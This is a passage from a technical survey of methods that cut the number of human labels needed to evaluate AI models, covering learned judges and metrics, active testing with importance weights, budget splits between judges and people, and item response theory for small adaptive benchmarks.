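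GPT-4 is also an old judge. A current language model might save more than 12% without extra training, and the experiment does not show whether a small fine-tuned reward model would still beat it.

### Newer models and familiar opponents

The experiment ignores the order in which the models appeared. The reward model usually trains on labels from models both newer and older than the omitted one, and both stronger and weaker. An evaluator facing a new release has labels only from earlier models, and the new one may be better than all of them. The models in the experiment are also old, since both sets of preferences date from 2023. The results therefore do not show how quickly the saving shrinks as target models differ more from the source models.

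Each test also compares the omitted model with models whose responses were in the training data, so the reward model has already learned from people's verdicts on one of the two models. On MT-Bench, where every model answers the same questions, it has probably trained on verdicts about the exact responses the other model gives in the test. Zhou and colleagues do not report setting any questions aside to prevent this.

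Some evaluators would have the same advantage in practice. A company might compare each new model with one reference model on a fixed list of prompts, so people would already have judged the reference model's responses many times. The saving in labels could be smaller when evaluators compare two new models or use new prompts.

A more realistic test would sort the models by release date, train the surrogate on labels from those released before a cutoff, and measure how many labels it saves on each later model. Comparing these savings with those from the leave-one-out test would show how much of the benefit depends on training on newer models. No one appears to have published such a test for label savings on human preferences.

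### Learned metrics in machine translation

Machine translation offers partial evidence, because researchers use the same metrics for several years while translation systems change. A learned metric is a judge trained on people's scores for earlier translations. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) calculated how many labels such metrics save when people compare two systems. For each pair of systems, they squared the correlation between the differences in human scores and the differences in metric scores, then averaged the results over all pairs.

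The table compares the best metric in four of their datasets with BLEU, an older measure that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation and is not trained on human scores.

| Dataset | Best metric | Its saving | BLEU's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX-XL | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX-XXL | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET-22 | 9.3% | 0.5% |
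| English–Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% |

Learned metrics thus save far more labels than word matching does, and about as many as reward models save on chatbot preferences. Gao and colleagues checked the calculated savings against the number of labels a study would need to detect the difference between two systems with 80% probability. The calculated savings correlated with the actual reduction in labels needed, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.99 across six datasets.

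The results for two versions of COMET come closest to testing whether an older metric is still useful on newer systems. Judging by its name, COMET-20 dates from 2020, two years before the systems in the 2022 datasets. It would have saved 9.1% of the labels for English–German, 6.1% for English–Russian and 3.7% for Chinese–English. COMET-22 would have saved 14.0%, 10.2% and 9.3%. The older version would therefore have saved between 40% and 65% as many labels as the newer one. Newer training labels may not explain the whole gap, since the designers may have improved the metric in other ways too.

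The kind of human score also seems to matter. In the 2022 datasets, annotators used MQM, marking individual errors and rating how serious each one is. The names of the MetricX versions suggest that some were trained on MQM scores and others on direct assessments, in which people give a translation one overall score. The MQM versions saved more in all three language pairs. On English–Russian, for example, they saved 12.8% and 13.5%, compared with 8.7% and 9.4% for the others. In the 2023 English–Chinese dataset, where people gave overall scores, MetricX-23 saved only 6.1%, while BERTScore, which measures similarity to a reference translation and is not trained on human scores, saved 11.3%. A mismatch between the kinds of score could explain this, although Gao and colleagues do not test it.

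The judge that ranks whole systems best may not save the most labels, so an evaluator choosing among judges should compare their label savings directly. On English–German, COMET-20's ranking of the systems agreed best with the human ranking, but COMET-20 came tenth among the metrics in label saving. A metric can rank systems well by their average scores without reliably predicting which system did better on each text, and label saving depends on those predictions.

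Differences in human scores between two translations of the same text are hard to predict. Averaged over all metrics and pairs in the Chinese–English data, the correlation with human scores was 0.34 for single translations and 0.17 for these differences. Squaring these correlations gives savings of roughly 12% and 3%. Even so, giving the two systems different texts would have doubled the variance of the estimated difference in this dataset.

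### Surrogates that read a model's activations

Some surrogates use a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, as well as the text itself. Because activations differ between models, a surrogate trained on one model's activations cannot simply take another's as input, but the labelled responses used to train it may still be reusable.

In *TRACE*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a detector of harmful responses. Their method learns a codebook of 800 recurring patterns in a model's activations. A small neural network then processes the activations and the matching patterns word by word and predicts whether the response is harmful. They used three models of similar size, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and InternLM3-8B, with 9,000 labelled responses from each.

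To reuse Llama's labelled responses for Qwen, for instance, they ran the text of those responses through Qwen and recorded its activations. They trained a new codebook and detector on these activations with the old labels, and tested the detector on Qwen's own responses. They did the same with Kelp, an earlier detector that also uses activations. The table gives F1 scores on completed responses. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that are harmful with the share of harmful responses that are flagged, and its maximum is 1.

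| Target model | Source of training responses | TRACE | Kelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.933 | 0.900 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.910 | 0.824 |
| Qwen | InternLM | 0.933 | 0.875 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.966 | 0.916 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.952 | 0.779 |
| Llama | InternLM | 0.944 | 0.605 |
| InternLM | InternLM | 0.925 | 0.906 |
| InternLM | Qwen | 0.918 | 0.909 |
| InternLM | Llama | 0.887 | 0.893 |

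TRACE's F1 fell by at most 0.038 in these tests, and by at most 0.054 when it had to flag harmful responses before they were complete. Kelp's results varied much more. When it was trained on InternLM's responses, its F1 on Llama's fell to 0.605. About 45% of Llama's test responses were harmful, so a detector that flagged every response would have scored 0.62.

F1 does not measure label saving directly, but one extra assumption allows a rough conversion. If the detector misses as many harmful responses as it wrongly flags safe ones, its correlation with the labels is

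ρ = 1 − (1 − F1) / (1 − p),

where p is the share of harmful responses. TRACE's largest loss was on InternLM, where p is 0.385. The fall in F1 from 0.925 to 0.887 would reduce the saving from about 77% to 67% for an evaluator estimating how often the model gives harmful responses. Even the lower figure is far above the savings on chatbot preferences, probably because people's preferences between two acceptable answers are much harder to predict than whether a response is harmful.

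Although they reused the responses, Garg and colleagues still had to train a new codebook and detector for each target model. This required access to the model's activations, which companies do not usually provide when they offer a model only through an online service. They also kept detector settings they had tuned earlier on the target model's own labelled responses, so an evaluator without such labels might get somewhat worse results. The experiment is evidence about saving human labour only to the extent that people, rather than another model, supplied the labels.

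### When there are few old labels

Many projects have only a few dozen labels from earlier models, too few for the kind of training that Chatbot Arena allows. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses such labels to choose and weight judges that need little or no training.

The method has a language model write 17 candidate judges for the task, most of them instructions to score an output on one criterion or against a detailed rubric. It adds these to a bank of 48 existing metrics and picks the 30 most relevant. A partial least squares regression then finds the weighted combination of their scores that best follows the human labels, and the method keeps the five judges with the largest weights. This type of regression is suitable when there are almost as many judges as labels and the judges largely agree with one another.

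With 57 training labels, the combined judge's scores for product descriptions had a Kendall correlation of 0.38 with people's verdicts. The correlation was 0.27 for a single language model judge that followed the original annotation instructions and 0.05 for a small language model fine-tuned on the labels. In tests with three larger datasets, the correlation levelled off after about 80 labels.

Training on few labels can make the weights unreliable. For travel plans, the combined judge was trained on 37 labels and had a correlation of 0.37 using Qwen3-32B but −0.03 using GPT-4o-mini. The single GPT-4o-mini judge, which used no training labels, reached 0.20. More labels do not guarantee a gain. On a large set of ratings of chatbot answers, the combined judge reached 0.34 using Qwen3-32B, while the single judge reached 0.33.

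The fine-tuned small model also did badly on that large dataset, with a correlation of 0.04, so a shortage of labels cannot be the only reason it failed. Its starting point may matter more. Ryan and colleagues fine-tuned a general language model, while the reward models that succeeded on Chatbot Arena could already predict preferences before they were trained on any Chatbot Arena labels.

Ryan and colleagues tested their judges on further outputs from the same datasets, so their results do not show how much accuracy a judge loses on a new target model. They did find that judges built with one language model worked less well when run with another, and they recommend repeating the whole procedure whenever a better judging model comes out. To do that, an evaluator has to keep the old outputs and their human labels, not just the finished judge.

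## Choosing which outputs people should label

So far, every output in the pool has had the same chance of being labelled by a person. If the target model does well, a random sample consists mostly of good outputs, which provide little information about how bad the failures are. Active testing, which Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a surrogate to predict where the target model's loss is high. The evaluator samples those items more often and then weights the labels to correct for the uneven sampling.

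### The sampling rule and the weights

Let f(x) be the target model's answer to input x, and π(y|x) the surrogate's probability that the right label is y. The predicted loss of item i is

a(i) = sum over y of π(y|xᵢ) × loss(f(xᵢ), y).

The chance of drawing item i next is its share of the predicted loss among the items that nobody has labelled yet:

q(i) = a(i) / (sum of a over the unlabelled items).

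If answers are either right or wrong, a(i) is the surrogate's estimated probability that the target's answer is wrong. If a person passes or fails each output, a(i) is the judge's estimated probability that the person will fail it.

If the predictions were perfect, an item with half of the pool's total loss would have a 50% chance of selection, and dividing its loss by 0.5 would give the total. Dividing any other item's loss by its own chance of selection would give the same total, so one label would be enough. Real predictions are imperfect, but the closer they are to the true losses, the less the estimate depends on which items the evaluator draws.

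The weights come from the levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE), which Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth published in 2021. For a pool of N items and M labels, the estimate is the average of v × loss over the labelled items. The item drawn at step m has the weight

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [ 1/((N − m + 1) q) − 1 ],

where q is its chance of selection at that step. With equal chances, q is 1/(N − m + 1), every weight is 1, and the formula gives the plain average. Items with a higher chance than that get a weight below 1, and items with a lower chance get a weight above 1.

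### A pool of four outputs

Suppose the pool has four outputs and a person can label two of them. The predicted losses in the table add up to 1, so each output's predicted loss is also its chance of selection on the first draw.

| Output | True loss | Predicted loss | Weight if drawn first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.89 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.00 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.00 |

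The true average loss is 0.40. If the evaluator draws A first, the remaining predicted losses add up to 0.5, so C has a chance of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, of being drawn next. If C is drawn, its weight is 1/(3 × 0.2), or 1.67, and the estimate is (0.67 × 0.8 + 1.67 × 0.2)/2, or 0.43.

Two outputs can be drawn in 12 possible orders, which give estimates from 0.36 to 0.50. The average of these estimates is exactly 0.40 when each counts in proportion to how likely its order is. The standard error is 0.03, compared with 0.14 for two outputs drawn with equal chances. If the estimates left out the weights, their average would be 0.51, because the sample contains too many bad outputs.

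Now suppose the surrogate mixes up A and D, predicting a loss of 0.1 for A and 0.5 for D. The estimates still average 0.40, but the standard error rises to 0.31, more than twice that of random sampling. If the evaluator draws C and then A, the estimate is 1.4, although no output has a loss above 0.8. A poor surrogate can do more harm here than in PPI++, where λ shrinks towards zero if the judge is useless. Evaluators usually limit this harm by giving every item a minimum chance of selection. This also keeps the estimate unbiased, since an item with no chance of selection could never contribute to it.

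### Letting the surrogate fill in the missing labels

LURE has weaknesses even with a decent surrogate. It fixes each item's weight when the item is drawn, so weights from an early, poorly trained surrogate remain in the estimate. Label noise also directly affects the estimate. To avoid both problems, *Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) uses the surrogate to predict the loss on every item in the pool and averages these predictions. It uses the new labels only to retrain the surrogate.

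At each step of this method, the evaluator labels the item with the highest score on a measure called XWED, rather than drawing items at random. The score is higher for items whose label the surrogate could still learn much about and on which the target's loss may be high. In tests on image classifiers, Kossen and colleagues report consistently better results than with earlier methods.

The disadvantage is that the surrogate's errors enter the estimate directly. In the four-output example, the predicted losses average 0.25, well below the true 0.40. Labelling A and B would improve the estimate only to the extent that retraining on them improved the predictions. If the surrogate cannot represent the true pattern of losses, or is trained poorly, the estimate is biased.

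### Language models as surrogates

Retraining a surrogate after every label takes a lot of computation when the surrogate is a language model. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead built the surrogate by putting labelled examples into a language model's prompt (in-context learning). They used 50 examples for most tasks and did not update the surrogate afterwards.

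The experiments covered five text-classification tasks: sentiment in film reviews (SST-2), sentiment in financial news, subjective versus objective sentences, hate speech, and the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 70B and Gemma-3 4B served as both targets and surrogates. The main comparison used four tasks, the two Llama models and budgets of up to 400 labels. Median error was 32% lower than with random sampling, and reductions of 25% to 50% were typical.

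These figures refer to squared error, which is inversely proportional to the number of labels under random sampling. Matching a 32% reduction in squared error with random sampling would take 1/0.68, or about 1.47, times as many labels. The reduction therefore means about 32% fewer labels for the same error, or a margin of error about 18% narrower for the same number of labels. If the same reduction applied to a pass rate, the baseline of 1,070 labels would fall to about 730. It may not apply, because Berrada and colleagues used a logarithmic loss, which is very large when a model is confidently wrong. They also took the median over repeated runs, which barely reflects rare, large errors like the estimate of 1.4 above.

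The method worked much better on some targets than on others. The table shows the change in squared error relative to random sampling at 400 labels, calculated from the paper's reported errors. All the models had examples in their prompts.

| Task | 7B target, 70B surrogate | 70B target, 70B surrogate | 70B target, 7B surrogate | 70B target, Gemma surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | −70% | −44% | −35% | −40% |
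| Subjectivity | −65% | −24% | +3% | −17% |
| Hate speech | −35% | +3% | +4% | −4% |
| SST-2 | −3% | +243% | −6% | +33% |
| MMLU | −54% | +40% | +30% | +3% |

The savings were large on most tasks when the surrogate was much stronger than the target. When the target was the strongest model, as it would be for someone evaluating a new leading model, active testing did no better than random sampling in 8 of the 15 combinations, although some of those differences are small enough to be chance. Half of the targets behind the 32% figure had no examples in their prompts, and some of those performed very poorly. Llama-2 70B, for instance, got only 26% of the financial news right without examples.

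With these fixed surrogates, active surrogate estimators gave good results for the 70B model on hate speech but otherwise did much worse than LURE. Because the surrogates aren't retrained, the estimate stays the same however many labels people provide.

Berrada and colleagues also claim that older models can be reliable surrogates for newer ones, because the Llama-2 models, from 2023, worked well for evaluating Gemma-3 4B, from 2025. But Llama-2 70B was more accurate than Gemma-3 4B on all five tasks when the prompt included examples. The result shows that a surrogate's age need not matter, but it provides little evidence about targets more capable than the surrogate.

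Weak surrogates brought almost no gain. Gemma-3 1B answered about 25% of the MMLU questions correctly, as expected from guessing among four options, and using it for active testing worked about as well as random sampling. On the subjectivity task, the 7B surrogate's predicted losses for the 70B model had a correlation of −0.03 with the actual losses, so its choices were close to random. Berrada and colleagues describe such failures as graceful, but on MMLU the two Llama surrogates raised the squared error for the 70B model by 30% and 40% compared with random sampling, so 400 chosen labels gave about the same accuracy as 300 random ones.

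### What wrong labels do

The worst result in the table, on SST-2, came from labeling errors in the dataset. Berrada and colleagues looked at the 45 items on which the 70B model had a loss above 5, meaning it gave the recorded label a probability below 0.7%. About 75% of those labels were wrong. On the mislabeled items, the model had given the right answer, and the 70B surrogate agreed with it, predicting almost no loss. The sampling rule therefore rarely chose these items but gave them large weights when it did.

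Berrada and colleagues set each item's minimum chance of selection at a tenth of its chance under random sampling, which allows weights of up to about 10. With 400 labels, an item with a loss of 5 and a weight of 10 adds 10 × 5/400, or 0.125, to the estimate, while the model's true average loss on the pool was 0.18. Most samples would miss such items and give an estimate that is too low, while a few would include one and give an estimate that is too high.

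Removing all 136 items with a loss above 3 solved the problem, but an evaluator who has not yet labelled the pool cannot do this. Using the weaker 7B surrogate avoided most of the damage, perhaps because it was less certain about the mislabelled items. Evaluations that rely on people's opinions of outputs could be more vulnerable, because a verdict that contradicts a confident surrogate has the same effect as a wrong label.

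### Labels on inputs

In all five tasks, people label the inputs, so Berrada and colleagues reduced the work of creating a reusable answer key. They did not test their method on people's judgments of generated answers.

A sample chosen for one model can still give an unbiased estimate for the next if the new model answers the same items. The LURE weights depend only on the selection probabilities, so they also correct the new model's average loss on the sample. The estimate may be less precise because the sampling favoured items on which the earlier model was likely to fail.

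Berrada and colleagues tested a variant that may suit this purpose better. It chooses items by the surrogate's uncertainty about the label, without using the target's answers. This way, the 7B surrogate chose good samples for the 70B model. For written answers, an evaluator could use the same idea to select prompts before the target model has answered any.

### Estimating the error from one run

Researchers can repeat an experiment many times and compare each estimate with the true value, but an evaluator has only one run. Berrada and colleagues use a bootstrap to estimate the error of a single run. They multiply each labelled item's loss by its weight, sample the same number of these products with replacement, and average them. They repeat this 1,000 times and use the variance of the averages as their estimate of the squared error.

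With at least 100 labels, the 95% intervals for the squared error contained its true value about 94% of the time in most cases. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure, 88%. The bootstrap has no theoretical guarantee here, because it treats the draws as independent when each one depends on the earlier ones. It also cannot account for items the run has missed. If an SST-2 sample contains none of the mislabelled items, the bootstrap will probably give a small error estimate.

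### Subtracting a prediction before sampling

Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, combine LURE with a control variate, the type of correction that PPI++ applies to random samples. A cheap predictor first labels the whole pool. Let P be the target's loss on an item if the predicted label is right, and P̄ the average of P over the pool. The LURE formula then uses

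loss − λ(P − P̄)

in place of each loss. As with PPI++, the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ.

In the four-output example, using the predicted losses as P and setting λ to 1 changes the true losses to 0.55, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.35. These adjusted losses still average 0.40 but differ much less, so it matters less which outputs people label. The method samples an output more often when its adjusted loss is likely to be far from zero.

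Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also recommend basing each output's chance of being selected on the root mean square of its possible losses, instead of their average. In plain LURE, an output with a 64% chance of failing would then be four times as likely to be selected as one with a 4% chance, instead of 16 times. Outputs that seem safe but fail would then get smaller weights.

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues tested the method on four tabular datasets and two image datasets, with 500 labels and 1,000 runs each. It nearly always had a lower median squared error than random sampling, LURE and active surrogate estimators, although the last of these sometimes did better with very few labels. Random sampling beat plain LURE on both image datasets, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly. They also derive confidence intervals that are valid in large samples, which the bootstrap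 does not guarantee. Their experiments did not include language models.

### Active testing for question answering

In multiple-choice tests, the answer options change from question to question, which makes a model's uncertainty hard to compare between questions. Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Active Testing*, have GPT-4o turn each question and the target's second-choice answer into a statement. The target then gives a probability p that the statement is true. Their best rule samples questions in proportion to

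−½ [ log p + log(1 − p) ].

Across three medical and science tests, this rule reduced the squared error by about 40% compared with random sampling. The gain on a new test could be smaller, because this rule was the best of nine and each result is an average of only 10 runs. Sampling by entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, nearly doubled the error overall.

Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues say that their rule gives less weight to questions on which the model is misleadingly confident. The published formula does the opposite, since its score rises from 0.69 at p = 0.5 to 2.3 at p = 0.99. Because the score never falls below 0.69, no question has a chance of selection near zero. Entropy does approach zero when a model is confident, so a confident mistake is unlikely to be selected and can receive a very large weight if it is. This may explain why entropy did so badly.

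Despite the paper's title, the target model only chooses among given options, and the labels are again on inputs. Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues leave open-ended questions and long answers to future work.

### Dividing a budget between a judge and people

If the judge also costs money, the evaluator has to decide how many outputs the judge should score and how many of those to send to people for labeling. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives the best split. The judge gives every output a score G, and people label each output with probability r. For each output that people label, the evaluator adds (H − G)/r to the judge's score, where H is the human label. The average over all outputs, labeled or not, is an unbiased estimate of the average human label.

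Let E be the average squared difference between H and G, s² the variance of the human labels, and k the judge's price divided by the price of a human label. The best fixed labelling rate is

r = √( k × E / (s² − E) ),

provided that E is below s²/(1 + k). With a less accurate judge, people should label every output and the evaluator should drop the judge.

Suppose a human label costs $5, a judge's score costs 5 cents, half the outputs are good, and the judge disagrees with people on 10% of all outputs. Then k = 0.01, s² = 0.25 and E = 0.10, so people should label about 8% of the outputs. To match the precision of 1,000 human labels, which would cost $5,000, the judge scores about 5,500 outputs and people label about 450 of them, for a total of about $2,520. If human labels cost 8 cents and the judge's scores cost 1 cent, using the same judge reduces the total cost by only 18%.

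When the judge is more reliable on some outputs than on others, the evaluator can vary how often people label them. The best labeling rate is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on the output, until that error reaches a threshold above which people label every output. If the judge's probabilities are accurate, its expected squared error at probability g is g(1 − g). People would then label an output with g = 0.5 about 3.6 times as often as one with g = 0.98.

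These rules require error rates that the evaluator does not know in advance. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried estimating them from earlier models. To estimate how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena, they fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B as the judge on comparisons between other models and used the same comparisons to set the sampling rule. The variable rate needed about 40% of the usual budget to reach a typical error of 5 points. However, the expensive rater in this test was Gemini 1.5 Flash rather than people, and its preferences may be easier for another language model to predict than theirs.

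If the transferred error rates are wrong, the estimate remains unbiased but costs more than necessary. The worst case is a judge that reports high confidence on outputs it often gets wrong, because people then label too few of them. Without suitable earlier data, the evaluator can have people label the first 200 outputs and set the rule from those. Angelopoulos and colleagues did this on a question-answering dataset in which people had judged whether each answer was correct and supported by its source. Labeling at a fixed rate and at a variable rate both improved on human labels alone, but the variable rate did only slightly better because the judge's stated uncertainty differed little between answers. A rule based on the judge's actual errors would often have done much better, so they suggest working on better estimates of a judge's uncertainty.

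## Using the score records of earlier models

An evaluator without a good judge may still have a table of source models' scores on the same items, with a row for each model and a column for each item. The table shows which items are hard, and it can also show which items represent many others and roughly where a new model's score is likely to fall.

### Difficulty, discrimination and ability

Item response theory (IRT) comes from standardised exams, where examiners use it to estimate a person's ability from the questions that person answered. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply its two-parameter model to language models. The probability that a model gets an item right is

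p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination sets how steeply that chance rises with ability. If the ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 73% when a is 1 and 88% when a is 2. A simpler one-parameter version gives every item the same discrimination.

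The evaluator first calibrates the items by finding the values of a, b and θ that best explain all the source models' results. The evaluator then keeps a and b fixed and uses the new model's answers to estimate only one number, θ. The formula works equally well if "right" means that a person passes the output.

Suppose there are six calibrated items and the target model has answered three of them. The last two columns assume an ability of 0.6.

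| Item | Discrimination a | Difficulty b | Result | Chance of a right answer | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | right | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| B | 2 | 0 | right | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| C | 2 | 1 | wrong | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| D | 2 | 0.5 | – | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| E | 1 | 0.2 | – | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| F | 2 | 3 | – | 0.01 | 0.03 |

An ability of 0 would give the three results a probability of 0.73 × 0.50 × 0.88, or 0.32. An ability of 1 would give 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.50, or 0.39. The estimate is about 0.6, the ability at which the probability is highest, at 0.44.

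An item's Fisher information, a²p(1 − p), measures how much its result helps to estimate the ability. It is largest when the item's difficulty equals the ability. The information from items A, B and C totals 1.71, so the standard error of the ability estimate is 1/√1.71, or 0.77. A 95% interval would run from about −0.9 to 2.1, so three answers narrow down the ability very little.

The predicted score on all six items is the two right answers plus the chances of a right answer on each of the three unanswered items, divided by six. This is (2 + 0.55 + 0.60 + 0.01)/6, or 0.53. The plain average of the three results is 0.67, but it doesn't account for the unanswered items being harder on the whole.

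If the model had answered all three items correctly, the best-fitting ability would be infinite. Hofmann and colleagues avoid this by adding a prior, a distribution of plausible abilities before the model has answered anything. If the earlier models' abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a normal prior with those values lowers the estimate in the example from 0.6 to 0.38. The prior also gives a starting estimate for a model with no results, though the number of labels it replaces depends on how closely the new model resembles the earlier ones.

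### Items that stand for many others

*tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) uses score records to shrink large benchmarks to a few "anchor" items. The simplest version of the method compares items by their columns in the table. If every source model gets two items either both right or both wrong, one item can stand for both. A clustering algorithm sorts the items into groups, and the item nearest the centre of each group becomes its anchor. The new model answers only the anchors, and each result counts in proportion to the size of its group. For example, if three groups have 50, 30 and 20 items and the model gets only the second group's anchor wrong, its estimated score is 70%.

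These groups can reflect coincidences among the source models, so Polo and colleagues also grouped items by their IRT parameters. Their IRT model includes several kinds of ability, so items in the same group are about equally hard and need similar abilities.

The final estimate is a weighted average of the anchors' result and the score that the IRT model predicts. The weight on the anchors' result is

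λ = B² / (B² + v/n),

where n is the number of anchors, B is the typical error of the IRT predictions, and v is the variance of a single result. Polo and colleagues divide v by 4 because anchors represent the benchmark better than random items do. With v at 0.05 after this division and B at 3 percentage points, λ is 0.64 for 100 anchors and 0.31 for 25. With fewer results, the estimate therefore depends more on the IRT model. B comes from fitting the IRT model to some source models and testing it on others, so it may be too low for a new model unlike any of them.

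One test of the method used 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of benchmark results, with the oldest three quarters as source models. With 100 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, the estimates for the newest quarter were off by about 2 points on average. In a separate test with a random split, the error stayed below about 4 points for all but one very weak model.

Compared with random sampling, the anchors save roughly 75% of the questions, not the 99% these results seem to imply. With a true score near one half, 100 random questions give an average error of about 4 points, and about 400 would bring it down to 2. With anchors, the evaluator loses the guarantee of an unbiased estimate, because items outside the anchor set can never be selected.

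Polo and colleagues also tested 40 models specialised in fields such as biology and finance. Anchors based on the columns of the table became less accurate, while those based on IRT parameters were only slightly affected.

### Choosing each item after the last answer

Anchors are the same for every model, but an item that separates two weak models may be too easy to separate two strong ones. Hofmann and colleagues' method, Fluid Benchmarking, therefore chooses items during the test. After each answer, it re-estimates the model's ability and selects the unanswered item that would give the most information about it. In the example, it would select D. F would be almost useless because the target would almost certainly get it wrong.

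Hofmann and colleagues calibrated the items of six benchmarks on 102 source models. They then tested six other models, each at 61 to 94 points during its training. To check whether the scores measured a general ability, they compared each model's rank on one benchmark with its rank on another of the same kind. The table gives the average distance between the two ranks, so lower is better.

| Items per benchmark | Random items, plain average | Random items, IRT ability | Adaptive items, IRT ability |
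|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

At every size, more than half of the improvement came from scoring the answers with IRT, and the rest came from choosing the items adaptively. Adaptive choice did more than IRT scoring to keep scores steady between successive points in training. With 100 items, a measure of how much the scores jumped was 19.8 for plain averages, 17.8 for IRT with random items and 6.1 for IRT with adaptive items.

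Adaptive choice also avoided questions with wrong answer keys, which had caused the worst result in active testing. Random sets of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 for adaptive sets. Mislabelled questions tend to have low discrimination, because strong models are marked wrong on them as often as weak ones. The information formula squares discrimination, so these questions are rarely chosen.

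The evaluator can stop once the standard error is small enough. For one model on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, reaching that point took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through. Other researchers report similarly short tests. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes a method that used 41 of HellaSwag's 5,600 items, with an average error of 0.157 on the ability scale. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) reports using 50 questions out of 37,682.

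An ability estimate is different from a pass rate. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, ranking more than 3,000 models by ability instead of accuracy moved 23% to 31% of them by more than 10 places. An evaluator who needs a pass rate has to calculate it from the model's predicted chance of success on every item. Averaging the results on the chosen items would not work, because the method favours items that the model has about a 50% chance of getting right.

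The item parameters also go out of date. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating them regularly, partly because items that every source model got wrong look equally hard in the record.

### How small a difference a subset can detect

An average error of 2 points is often larger than the difference between competing models. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured how far apart two models' scores must be on a full benchmark for a small subset to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. They call this the minimum detectable ability difference. They used up to 300 source models to choose the subsets and tested the subsets on other models from the same leaderboards.

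With only 10 items, Anchor Points did best. This earlier method clusters items by how confident the source models are in the right answers. It still needed a difference of 3 points on MMLU, 3.5 on the harder MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks) and 6.5 on GPQA (a set of difficult science questions). On MMLU, tinyBenchmarks needed 12.5 points and random sampling needed 20.

The advantage over random sampling faded as the subsets grew. With about 250 items, random sampling was competitive with the other methods, and every method could detect differences of 2 points or less. On BIG-Bench Hard, the smallest difference the tinyBenchmarks method could detect fell from 16 points with 10 items to 4 with 100 and 1 with 1,000. Anchor Points was the best method for tiny subsets but the worst for 1,000 items. Yauney and colleagues suspect that its groups become too uneven, so a few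 anchors represent a large share of the benchmark.

Similar models are the hardest to rank. Yauney and colleagues compared 32 models with 8 billion parameters each on MMLU-Pro, where most scored between 27% and 40%. With 25 items, no method could reliably detect differences below 5 points, yet 51% of the pairs of models differed by 5 points or less. Even with 1,000 items, 21% of the pairs were too close for most methods to rank reliably.

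Getting the order right 80% of the time is also a weak standard. Under random sampling, it requires a true difference of 0.84 standard errors, while a test at the 5% level that detects the difference with 80% probability requires 2.8. A random subset that meets the first standard for models 2 points apart would meet the second only for models almost 7 points apart.

### From model runs to human labels

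In all these experiments, anchors and adaptive tests saved model runs but no human labels. Polo and colleagues' experiment on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those of a reference model, came closest to a human evaluation. Using 100 of the benchmark's 805 prompts saved model runs and calls to GPT-4.

Zouhar and colleagues used IRT as one of their methods for choosing texts for human evaluation, and it outperformed random selection for both translations and summaries. But they saved about 30% of the labels, much less than the benchmark studies suggest.

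Calibration is difficult when a human evaluation covers only a few source models, as EuroExec does. Human raters also often score answers on a scale, while the basic IRT model only handles answers marked right or wrong. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) extends adaptive testing to continuous scores.

Adaptive choice also slows people down, because the method needs each verdict before it can choose the next item. In a study like EuroExec, that would leave most of the experts waiting. Choosing items in batches would help, but each choice would then rest on less information. An adaptive test may also avoid items on which people disagree, because they tend to have low discrimination, even if the evaluator cares about them.

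### Adding old information to preference ratings

Human preferences need a different kind of record. Chatbot Arena's organisers turn users' votes into a rating for each model. They use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that the first model wins depends only on the difference between the two ratings:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)/400)).

On this scale, a model with a 100-point lead has a 56% chance of winning. The usual approach fits separate ratings for each task, such as coding or Chinese questions, without using votes on the same models from other tasks.

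Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *Polyrating*, fit all the votes together. Each model has a base rating and a modifier for each task:

rating on a task = base rating + task modifier.

Each modifier has a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The method fits the ratings to the votes, with a penalty of (modifier)²/(2σ²) for each modifier. A model with few votes on a task therefore keeps a rating close to its base rating, and more votes can move the rating further away.

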